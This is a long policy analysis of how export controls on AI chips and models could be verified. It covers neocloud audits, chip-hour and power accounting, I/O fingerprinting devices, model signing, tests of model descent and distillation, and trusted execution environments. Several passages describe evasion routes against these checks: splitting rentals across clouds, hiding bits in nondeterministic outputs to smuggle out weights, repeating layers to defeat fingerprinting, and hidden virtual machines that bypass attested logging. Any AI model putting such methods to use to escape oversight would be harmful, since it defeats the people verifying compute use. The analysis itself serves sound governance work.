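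The peak speed also depends on the number format. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same 30 days at 40% could come to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One of Megaspeed's contracts with Apex, worth $1.1 billion, has the same ambiguity. It adds "44,820 petaflops" of capacity, or 44,820,000 trillion operations a second. If those are 16-bit operations, the capacity equals about 45,000 H100s and the TPP is 717 million. If they are 4-bit operations, the TPP is 179 million. Both figures are far above the 12,000,000 threshold in the November 2026 rule, which came after the contract, but in a closer case the auditor would need to know the number format.

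The November rule limits capacity, so it avoids the problem of utilization. An auditor can use the same logs to check compliance. The totals that Avellar and Grunewald want cloud companies to report twice a year wouldn't work for this, because a customer that had 2,000 chips for one week would look small in them.

It is harder to find customers who are missing from the records altogether. An auditor can do this by accounting for every chip-hour. A neocloud with 2,000 H100s has 1,440,000 chip-hours to sell in 30 days. If it bills customers for only 900,000, the other 540,000 are unexplained, equal to 750 chips running all month. The neocloud may say that these chips were idle. But an H100 can draw up to 700 watts when busy and much less when idle, so 750 busy chips could add about half a megawatt to the site's electricity use. The auditor can check that use with the power company, which has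 no reason to help the neocloud hide a customer.

### When a customer uses several clouds

Even an honest cloud company sees only what a customer does on its own chips. If the customer in the example rented 200 chips from each of five companies, each would report about 2 × 10²³ FLOP and might not notice anything unusual. The November rule has the same gap, because it adds up chips only within one data center or several linked ones. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of two unconnected neoclouds, for a total of 1,400 chips, and the TPP at each would be about 11.1 million, which is under the threshold.

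Splitting is more useful for some purposes than others. The chips training a single large model exchange data constantly, so spreading them over data centers without fast links is slow and awkward. Serving a finished model to users, running many small experiments and generating training data are all easy to divide. A limit that doesn't account for splitting will therefore slow down someone training one very large model more than someone who wants a lot of computing in general.

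Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share records, as banks already do to spot fraud that no single bank could see. The companies would need a common way to identify customers, because a buyer could use a different subsidiary at each cloud. The records would match only if every cloud had traced its customer to the same ultimate parent. Cloud companies also compete, so they won't want to exchange customer lists. They could instead send the records to a central body that tells them only when a customer's combined use is too high.

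### Why bills don't show the purpose

A bill for 1,000 H100s for 720 hours looks the same whether the customer trained a chatbot, simulated proteins or ranked products for an online shop. Megaspeed's records, an extreme example, contain $13.3 billion of entries but nothing about how anyone used the computing.

The purpose can nevertheless decide whether a company needs a license. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems. Avellar and Grunewald also point to a BIS policy under which Americans may need a license to help train AI models for an organization based in an embargoed country if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The amount of computing is a poor guide to such uses, because some of the most dangerous may not need much.

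In the simplest approach, the customer declares what it intends to do with the chips, and an auditor with local knowledge checks business registers, annual reports and accounts to see whether this is plausible for the customer's line of business. A small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips would deserve a closer look.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low, because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would justify the computing. The method would also have been no use against Apex, because Alibaba develops AI models and a declaration that its subsidiary wanted chips to train them would have been plausible. The concern about Apex was who owned it, which is a matter for the customer check.

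### Guessing the work from power and network data

An auditor can learn more by measuring the machines' power use and network traffic. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips working in step, calculating, exchanging results and calculating again. Their power use rises and falls together, and they send a lot of data to each other but little out of the building. A model answering questions for the public sends out a stream of small messages and is usually busiest when its users are awake.

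Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found that several proposals for enforcing international AI agreements combine such measurements with inspectors, cameras and reruns of declared work. They expect this combination to be enough at a site that inspectors already control. But they don't say how often a classifier would be right, and their confidence rests partly on inspectors being able to cut the power as a last resort if doubts remain. A neocloud with paying customers would be unlikely to accept that risk.

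The categories an export auditor would care about are also harder to tell apart than training and inference. A recommender system and a language model can both involve long training runs on many chips. Modern training often includes reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and then learns from the good ones, so part of the training looks like inference. A customer who knew what the classifier measured could also run pointless calculations to change the pattern, though the wasted chip time is some deterrent. Power and network data are therefore better for deciding which customers to question than for deciding who has broken a rule.

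### Recording what goes in and out

A more thorough approach is to keep a tamper-proof record of all data that enters or leaves a data center, and later rerun a sample of the work to check whether the operator described it honestly. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device for making the record. They had agreements between rival states in mind, so they assumed that both the operator and the verifier would cheat if they could.

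Their device relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of bits calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the data. The process has five steps:

1. All traffic between the data center and the outside world passes through the device.
2. The device overwrites parts of each message that the operator could use to hide information, such as arbitrary numbers in its header. The two sides generate the replacement numbers jointly, so that neither controls them. The device also releases messages on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a code.
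3. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
4. The operator stores the original data.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a separate secure facility, which reruns the work and checks that the result has the same hash. The verifier learns whether it matches without seeing the data.

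A small random sample of the operator's records can be enough. If the operator has lied about a fraction p of its records and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one lie is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Checking 3,200 records gives about a 96% chance of catching an operator who has lied about one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

Storage would be affordable too. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the operator of a 100,000-chip cluster constantly generating text would have to keep up to 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. The calculation uses deliberately wasteful assumptions, so the real figure could be far lower.

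Nobody has yet built the device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software, which handled about 39 million bits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as much. They note that specialized equipment already does the individual steps at that speed, for example on stock exchanges, and they expect that a small engineering team could build a demonstration in a few months. That estimate seems reasonable, but the complete system has not been tested against people trying to defeat it.

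The design also has a gap that faster equipment would not close. Rerunning an AI model doesn't always give exactly the same text, because chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest operator can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits can be hidden in each token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. For 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes models give identical results every time would close most of this gap, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published such software.

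The device also can't detect secret work whose results never leave through the monitored cables, for example because someone carries them out on a disk or sends them by radio. Cankaya and colleagues leave physical security and the rerunning itself to others.

The design suits a company that runs its own model and answers questions from the public, because that company has everything it needs to repeat the work. The biggest obstacle to using the design for export controls is that a neocloud, which rents out chips, usually has neither its customers' models nor the keys to their encrypted traffic. The neocloud could record hashes, but it couldn't rerun anything without its customers' help, and the customer BIS is most interested in is the least likely to help.

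### How much should an auditor see?

Each step toward knowing the purpose requires the customer to give up more of its secrets:

| Evidence | What it can show | What the customer gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Customer file | Who owns the customer | Its shareholders and business plans |
| Logs and bills | How many chips it had, and for how long | The size and timing of its projects |
| Power and network data | What type of work it probably did | When it trains models and how busy its service is |
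| Recorded inputs and outputs | Whether the work was what it declared | Its data and model, to the secure facility |

Even hashes can reveal the data behind them. If each hash covered a single token, a verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or calculating each hash over many messages, so that there are too many possibilities to try.

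For most neocloud customers, the evidence in the first two rows of the table is probably enough. The November rule mainly depends on who the customers are and how much capacity they have, and an auditor can establish both without learning what they are working on. More intrusive evidence makes sense when a company claims an exemption that depends on purpose, or when BIS has attached conditions to a particular license.

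### What is already operating?

The platforms that trace ownership are ordinary commercial products, but Avellar and Grunewald classify compute provisioning audits as novel, meaning that nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. A few projects in the Gulf are at a stage between these two.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has announced an "Assurance Compute Framework" for Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on chips and AI. Avellar and Grunewald describe the framework as under development and meant to show what customers use computing for. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) describes it as already operating, inside a controlled computing environment that the US government has validated, and credits it with producing AI models such as JAIS 2. Both descriptions could be right if G42 runs the system for its own work and has yet to extend it to other Pax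 Silica countries. Alvarez & Marsal, a consulting firm, is not a neutral source, because it discloses that the people who wrote the report helped to design and build the underlying environment while at another firm.

Alvarez & Marsal also works on a project that is clearly running, the Shaheen III supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university. The supercomputer's AI chips arrived under a US export license with security conditions, and the firm serves as KAUST's third-party security consultant with the Commerce Department's approval. So at least one private firm is already paid to help oversee how a foreign customer uses controlled chips.

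Alvarez & Marsal calls the KAUST and G42 projects "flagship proofs, not yet a population", because both had strong government backing and individually negotiated license conditions. Its evidence that the controls work is mostly that KAUST has a fast supercomputer and G42 has trained good models, which shows that the controls don't prevent useful work. Someone would have to pose as a forbidden user and try to get access to test whether the controls would catch one.

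## Can a model's origin be proved?

A developer can prove that a model file is the one it released, and outsiders can often show that one openly published model descends from another. Nobody can yet prove to a skeptical outsider which data and chips were used to train a large model. People call all three "provenance", but each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

Marking AI-generated content is different from proving a model's origin. Content credentials, a standard from the industry group C2PA, attach a signed record to a picture or video that describes how it was made. A newspaper may learn from the record that a picture came from an image generator, but not where the generator's weights came from. However, according to C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a credential that contains a training dataset's hash lets users check that nobody has altered the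 dataset.

For most open models, the only evidence of origin is what the uploader chose to write. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held 2.9 million of them in July 2026. Uploaders can name the base model, but they don't have to, and nobody checks. More than 60% of models on the site have no documented parentage, according to a count cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

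### Signing a model file

OpenSSF Model Signing is a free standard that lets users check that their copy of a model matches what the developer published. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process with four main steps:

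1. The developer's software calculates a hash of each file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key and saves the signature in a separate file.
4. A user checks the signature with the matching public key, recalculates the hashes on the downloaded copy and compares them with the manifest.

If anyone has changed even one weight along the way, the hashes won't match.

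A developer who signs files with a private key has to keep it secret for years, because anyone who steals it can sign malicious files with it. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by letting the developer log in with an existing account and issuing a certificate that soon expires. It also records signatures in a public log, described in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, so a developer can notice if someone else signs in its name. Nvidia has signed every model in its NGC catalog since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models, has adopted the same standard.

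A valid signature shows who signed a file, but not whether their claims about it are true. If a startup downloads Alibaba's Qwen model, trains it a little further and signs the result as a model it built from scratch, the signature will pass every check. Alibaba's signature on the original can't reveal the copying, because the extra training has changed the hash of the weights.

The signature also doesn't cover anything that happened before signing. An employee could alter the weights between the end of training and publication. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore recommends signing as early as possible, and again at publication. Because the check needs a copy of the file, customers of an online service can't use it to find out which model is answering them.

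### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials lists what went into an AI system, including its models, datasets and software. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published recommended fields for these lists. They include the model's hash and lineage, meaning any earlier model that the developer fine-tuned or distilled to make it. Another field is for the signature of whoever wrote the list, who may not be the developer.

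The G7 calls these "minimum elements" but says they are not mandatory. In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) count 48 of them and object that an optional list can't serve as a minimum. Some fields, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies could fill them in quite differently. That would make it hard for buyers to compare suppliers and for software to read the answers.

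A bill of materials is the supplier's own statement, and it becomes assurance only if someone else tests the entries. A supplier with something to hide is most likely to falsify the lineage field.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published evidence that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, but Huawei denied it.

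The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), compares models by a statistical pattern in their weights. A language model is a stack of layers, each with several large tables of numbers. The method measures how widely the numbers in certain tables are spread in each layer, which gives a curve from the bottom of the stack to the top. Further training changes the individual numbers but tends to preserve the curve's shape. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would mean identical shapes.

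According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued for days about whether HonestAGI's score of 0.927 was high, until someone showed that unrelated models usually score between about 0.3 and 0.7. HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun the numbers. The score looks suspicious, but it came from an anonymous accuser using its own new method. The result would have been much harder to dismiss if the two companies had agreed on a laboratory and a test beforehand.

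### How reliable are tests of descent?

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA, a free tool, partly in response to the Pangu dispute. It compares a sample of a model's weights with samples from 37 well-known base models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the sample is about 100 to 300 megabytes out of 15 gigabytes. The tool combines four kinds of similarity into a probability and identifies a parent model only if that probability is 0.90 or above.

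They tested the tool on models whose parentage the publishers had documented. It identified the right parent in all 13 scored cases and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The lowest score for a true match was 0.94, and the highest for a false one was 0.66. The result is good, but the test was small: if the 107 comparisons were independent, seeing no false alarms would still be consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 2.8%.

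The tool can also be fooled. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developer had made from a 32-layer model by repeating layers until it had 48. A company could do the same to hide a model's parent. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that the tool can't handle an adversary willing to do a lot of retraining.

Researchers also disagree about what such similarities mean. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compared a base model's true descendants with models that had a different starting point but trained on the same data. Several existing methods mostly detected similar data instead of common descent. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) found one pattern in six families of language models, including models trained independently, so sharing that pattern doesn't prove common descent. Both papers propose improved tests. Similar training data is therefore a serious defense for an accused company,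 and an examiner would need to rule it out.

If the weights are secret, a tester can compare the models' answers instead. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same random prompts and record how often they choose the same next token. For T prompts, the similarity of models f and g is:

μ = (number of prompts on which f and g choose the same token) / T

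A high μ isn't enough by itself, since unrelated models also agree on some prompts. The tester also compares the suspect with several control models known to be unrelated to it. If the suspect agrees with its alleged parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 480, the difference is far too large to be chance.

Nikolić and colleagues tested this method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Of the models it identified as descendants, 90% to 95% were correct (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the true descendants (its recall). The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

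Precision also depends on how many of the tested models are descendants. Suppose a test flags 85% of descendants and 5% of other models. If half of the tested models are descendants, about 94% of its flags are correct, but if only one in 20 is a descendant, fewer than half are correct. These tests are therefore much better for checking a specific suspicion than for screening every product on the market.

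### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. It becomes controversial when a company uses a competitor's model as the teacher without permission.

In distillation, the student model may start from a different base than the teacher, so its weights need not resemble the teacher's. Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation "invisible" to every test that compares weights. But the student does pick up a tendency to write like the teacher, and a tester can look for that.

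Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, do this by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect text from each possible teacher and calculate each version's average loss on it, which is lower when the model considers the text more probable. The score for a teacher is:

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the student

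If a model's loss on one teacher's text falls from 1.20 to 0.90 between versions, while its loss on another's falls from 1.10 to 1.00, the scores are 0.30 and 0.10, which points to the first teacher. Without the comparison with the earlier version, the test tends to favor whichever teacher writes the most predictable text.

When the true teacher was among the candidates, the method almost always identified it. It picked DeepSeek's R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly released models. Distillation on only 32 examples left enough of a trace for the method to identify the teacher of a small student.

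In a real dispute, though, the true teacher may not be among the candidates, or there may be no teacher at all, so the tester has to decide how large a gap between the scores counts as evidence. Rawat and colleagues' decisions were right 82.9% of the time when they set this threshold using other students of the same teacher. With an unfamiliar teacher, accuracy fell to 60.5%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. In 5 of 19 trials without the true teacher, the method wrongly identified one of the candidates as the teacher.

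*Poster* (2026), a preliminary study from October, reports a cleaner result. The researchers trained one group of models on a teacher's answers and another on independently written ones, and their test separated the two groups completely. However, the experiment was controlled, and they knew which teacher to look for.

Distillers can make detection harder. When Rawat and colleagues had a teacher answer in an unusual format, the method identified the teacher for only half of the students, although an adjustment raised that to three-quarters. The method also failed completely when given only R1's final answers, without the reasoning before them. Leading American developers hide most of their models' reasoning from users. They could run the test on their own private copies of that reasoning, but the accused company and the public would then have to trust the result without being able to check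 it.

### The accusations of 2026

American developers and the US government accused several Chinese companies of distillation in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may help explain why it is hard to tell a distiller from a busy customer.

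In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba as well. By September it had named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

In a joint advisory on September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say that distillation is the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. The agencies also describe a gray market of "transfer stations", which pass requests along so that the American developer can't see who sent them.

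In the Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a Chinese expert called Anthropic's accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

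The public evidence is mostly about access to the American models. Account records can show that someone used false identities to collect millions of answers, which would break Anthropic's terms however the answers were used, but they can't show how much those answers improved a particular Chinese model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The published numbers therefore don't establish the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy.

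Tests of the models themselves could fill part of this gap, because several of the accused companies publish their weights. Rawat and colleagues tried their method on DeepSeek-R1, and it ranked OpenAI's o1 near the top of the possible teachers. But it also ranked an Alibaba model near the top, and the researchers call these results preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI.

A positive test result would also not show how the student's developer got the teacher's text. Martindale writes that companies can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop than direct misuse. An independent examiner would need both the account records and the model test, and no Chinese developer has an obvious reason to cooperate.

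### Proving what went into training

Proof-of-learning is a way for a developer to show how it trained a model. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and records the data used between saves. A checker later picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the saved weights with the same data, and compares the result with the next save. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version for regulators, in which the chip would save the weights at intervals and send a hash to a server the checker trusts. Inspectors would then examine the logs of a sample of chips, which would tie the model to the hardware.

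In proof-of-training-data, a related proposal from 2023, the developer gives a checker its data, code and saved weights, and the checker tests whether they are consistent with each other. One test relies on a model being temporarily better at predicting data it has just trained on.

Other researchers soon found ways to forge convincing records for the early proof-of-learning schemes at less than the cost of real training. In April 2026, Ansari rated proofs of training as "requires R&D", his category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

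Ansari gives no figures for what the proofs would cost, but a rough estimate is possible. A saved copy of a model with 70 billion parameters, including everything needed to resume training, takes up about a terabyte. Storing a thousand copies, or a petabyte, would cost about €18,000 at the disk prices that Cankaya and colleagues used for their recording device. Repeating 20 of the 1,000 intervals would require 2% of the original computing, or about $1 million for a $50 million training run. This would give an 88% chance of catching a developer who had faked a tenth of the intervals, but only an 18% chance if the developer had faked a hundredth.

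Confidentiality is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The checker needs the training data, the code and the weights, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, are too inefficient for training on this scale. Both sides could instead agree on a neutral computing cluster and rerun the training there. An American regulator and an American developer might do that, but it is hard to imagine BIS and DeepSeek agreeing to it.

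Even a perfect record of training would not settle a distillation dispute. It could prove that a model trained on a certain file of questions and answers, but not whether a person or Claude had written the answers.

### Who would pay for proof of origin?

Export law now creates little demand for proof of a model's origin. BIS removed its control on model weights in November 2026, and it accepts exporters' own certification about weights trained on H200s sold to China.

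Bans on models from particular countries could create more need to prove a model's origin. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025, and the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress that June, would restrict federal agencies' use of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Enforcing a ban on DeepSeek's own app takes no forensic work, since the app carries DeepSeek's name. But an American company might build a coding assistant on Qwen, a Chinese model, and sell it under its own brand. If a ban covers such products, the agency needs to know the base model, and the seller has a reason to conceal it.

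This looks like the best opportunity for a private laboratory. The seller could show the laboratory its weights in confidence, and the agency would see only the result. But lawmakers would have to define which models count as Chinese. A test of weights could fairly reliably detect a model built on Qwen, but not an American base model trained on Qwen's answers. If the ban also covered distillation, honest sellers would run a real risk of being falsely accused.

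Developers who believe their models were distilled without permission have a strong motive to spend money, but mostly on detecting and blocking fraudulent accounts, which is ordinary security work using their own records. Independent proof of a model's origin matters to them only if they sue or ask the government to punish someone. Providing that proof could pay well, but there are unlikely to be many such cases.

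Copyright disputes have a similar problem. An author who suspects that a model trained on a certain book usually can't prove it from outside, and the developer has no reason to volunteer its records. In a lawsuit, a court can order the developer to produce them, which creates work for expert witnesses but not a regular service. Owners of open models have better evidence. A test of descent is well suited to a case that Nikolić and colleagues describe, in which a startup fine-tunes a model, ignores its license and claims to have built it from scratch.

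Supply-chain security has the most buyers, because any company that runs a model made by someone else wants to know that nobody has tampered with it. Bills of materials are already common for ordinary software, and Friedman and Leiserson report that several companies sell versions for AI. They also report that more than one major contractor says it already produces these internally, possibly because it expects the government to ask for them. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following the G7 guidance could also help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act.

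Auditors are starting to check for this as well. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells them to verify that developers sign their weights and validate them before use, and to review the licenses for training data.

But the basic tools are free. Anyone can sign a model with Sigstore or scan one with modelDNA in about two minutes, just as any website can get a free certificate from Let's Encrypt. Companies could still charge for keeping a large firm's inventory of models up to date, examining secret weights under a confidentiality agreement, or defending a disputed finding in court. Friedman and Leiserson think the market signals are still immature, and that buyers and sellers first need to agree on what a bill of materials must contain.

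## What can trusted execution environments prove about an AI service?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can prove that a particular program started on a genuine chip of a given kind, and it can stop the people who run the server from reading the data inside. It can't prove that the program is safe, where the chip is or what the customer intends to do. Companies built TEEs mainly to protect cloud customers from hackers and from the cloud company's own staff. Under export controls, the suspected company may own the server and have months of unsupervised access to it, and current TEEs are much weaker in that situation.

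### One confidential request, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarize patient records on a neocloud's server. The hospital doesn't want the neocloud to read the records, and the model's developer doesn't want it to copy the weights. With a TEE, the request works like this:

1. At the factory, the chip's manufacturer burns a unique secret key into the hardware. It also signs a certificate for the matching public key, which lets anyone recognize the chip as genuine.
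2. When the server starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before running it. The chip stores these hashes, called measurements, where later software can add to them but can't erase them.
3. The hospital's computer sends the server a new random number. The TEE creates a fresh pair of keys, and the chip signs a statement containing the measurements, the random number and the fresh public key. This statement is the attestation.
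4. The hospital's computer checks the signature and the certificates. It then compares the measurements with the values it expects from the approved software.
5. If they match, it encrypts the records with the fresh public key and sends them. The developer's key server runs the same checks, then sends the TEE the key that decrypts the weights.
6. The TEE decrypts the records and the weights, runs the model and sends back an encrypted answer.

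The chip usually keeps a running hash instead of a long list. Each time a component loads, it calculates:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the component)

If someone alters one driver or loads the same components in a different order, the final value changes and the comparison in step 4 fails.

Most of a model's computation happens on AI chips, so they need protection too, not just the server's main processor. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how Nvidia's H100 is protected, because Nvidia has published few details. The main processor, from Intel or AMD, encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that can share a server with others. A program inside the virtual machine collects the H100's chain of five certificates, which leads back to Nvidia, and checks with Nvidia whether any have been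 revoked. The H100 then signs a list of 64 measurements of its firmware and settings, and the program compares them with reference values from Nvidia. Data is encrypted when it travels between the two processors.

A key server should therefore check both the main processor and the AI chips before it releases any keys, as in the design Nvidia's *Attestation* describes. Intel sells a checking service that verifies the main processor's evidence itself and forwards the AI chips' evidence to Nvidia. One request can cover up to eight AI chips.

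### What attestation leaves out

If all the checks succeed and nobody has stolen the chip's keys, the hospital has good evidence that the approved software started on a genuine chip and that only this TEE can decrypt the records.

The chip's signature doesn't show that the software is safe. The chip would also sign the hash of a program that sends every prompt to the neocloud's managers. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the running program came from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source code separately and check that they get identical programs.

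Even a careful audit can miss something that the measurements don't cover. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) cites the security firm Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's private AI system, which emphasized this problem. A setting outside the measured software can change what a program does without changing its hash. The measurements also describe the software as it started, so they may not change if an attacker exploits a flaw later.

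Attestation doesn't include the chip's location either. To estimate it, a checker would have to time the chip's signed replies, as in ping-based verification. Nvidia says it collects the IP address and unique identity of each chip that uses its attestation service, but that address may belong to an intermediary.

Attestation is least useful for establishing the customer's purpose, and a TEE can make this harder, because a neocloud that can't read its customers' work can't notice when one of them is doing something forbidden. Gloria Z proposes building the controls into the attested program. The program could log how much computing each customer used, or refuse requests that lack a signature from an identity checker, and an auditor could confirm that these controls are in place without seeing anybody's data. This could work well for a company that serves one model through its own software.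 It is much harder for a neocloud that rents out whole machines, because each customer loads different software and there is no common program to audit.

An attestation also covers only one virtual machine. The owner could start another without the logging on the same server, and the auditor would see only the first. Gloria Z gives a rough example of a data center with 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the owner hides 1% of that capacity, that hidden capacity can do 10²⁴ operations in just under four months.

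A meter inside the chip could close this gap by counting every operation, whichever program requested it. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory use, but Ansari considers them weak against a dishonest owner because Nvidia designed them for debugging and because firmware can access them. He cites an estimate that proper meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough to matter.

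### Systems in use

Nvidia introduced confidential computing, its name for running AI chips inside a TEE, with the H100 and kept it in the newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia says attestation provides "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic and unmodified. The confirmation doesn't depend on the neocloud, but it does depend on Nvidia, which makes the chip, signs its certificates, supplies the reference values and runs the checking service. A hospital can probably accept that dependence, but a foreign government that distrusts American companies may not.

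Apple has gone furthest in letting outsiders check its system. *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, announced in 2024, for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements match software in a public log. Apple promises to publish that software within 90 days so that researchers can look for flaws. The servers have no remote login for administrators. A relay run by an outside company hides the user's IP address, which makes it hard for an attacker who controls one server to route a particular person's requests to it.

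Apple originally ran the service only on its own chips. In June 2026 it announced an extension to Google's data centers, which use Nvidia Blackwell chips, Intel processors and a Google security chip called Titan. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. Apple requires attestation based on keys from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised, so stealing one vendor's key should not be enough to expose that data. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says Google and Apple also built open-source software for the host machines. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview that summer.

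Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the company's own service, which runs its Gemini models on its AI chips, called TPUs. The servers check each other's attestations before exchanging data, but they compare the measurements with reference values that Google keeps internally. Google publishes hashes of the programs it uses, and said in November 2025 that it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open alternative, objects that the code is closed and that Google has released no program for outsiders to examine. With only a hash, outsiders can tell that a program has changed but not what it does.

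Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, presented as research, describes a design in which only a small "loader" program can decrypt users' data and pass it to the AI chip. The loader accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed. The rest of the inference software can change often without affecting security, but the design leaves physical security to the companies that run the data centers.

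Private firms already check parts of these systems, but their reports are narrower than a reader might expect:

- The accounting firm EY (2026) concluded that Apple's controls for preparing servers were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Each server has to pass five checks before it receives a certificate. EY did not examine physical security at three outside data center companies or the integrity of Apple's AI services. It also tells readers outside a few specified groups that they may not rely on its report.
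- The security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's system. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on it, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). The review left out the AMD-based confidential computing platform that much of the system depends on, as NCC Group states in its full report.
- DigiCert, which sells website certificates, provides attestation for Google's cloud that is separate from Google's own checks, InfoQ (2026) reports.

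EY restricts who may rely on its report, so a chip supplier or lender that wanted to act on such a report for export-control purposes would first have to persuade the auditor to include it among the parties that may rely on the findings.

### How much do TEEs slow a model down?

Running a model in confidential mode slows it only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found that H100s in this mode produced 4% to 8% less text per second. The loss shrank as the chips handled longer inputs and more requests at once. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reported that response times in private chat rose by less than 1% for models with more than 30 billion parameters.

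This makes sense given how the H100 works. It spends extra time encrypting data moving to and from the main processor, but Gu and colleagues explain that it doesn't encrypt its own memory, so calculations can run at nearly full speed. A large model does a lot of calculation for each word that goes in or out.

For a neocloud with 1,000 H100s, a 6% loss of speed is equivalent to losing 60 chips. That is a significant expense for a company with thin margins, but customers with confidential data may well pay enough to cover it. When Gu and colleagues wrote in 2025, Nvidia had not enabled confidential mode across several H100s at once. For the largest models, this was a bigger obstacle than the loss of speed.

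### When the suspect owns the machine

For the hospital, the main dangers are a hacker who breaks into the neocloud over the internet and an employee who misuses an administrator's account. Neither is likely to take a server apart, and locked cages and cameras can deter those who might. The neocloud also wants the protection to work, because that protection is part of what it sells.

Speedmatrix, by contrast, owns its servers and would itself be the subject of any check. Such a company can keep a server for as long as it likes, hire specialists and turn off the cameras.

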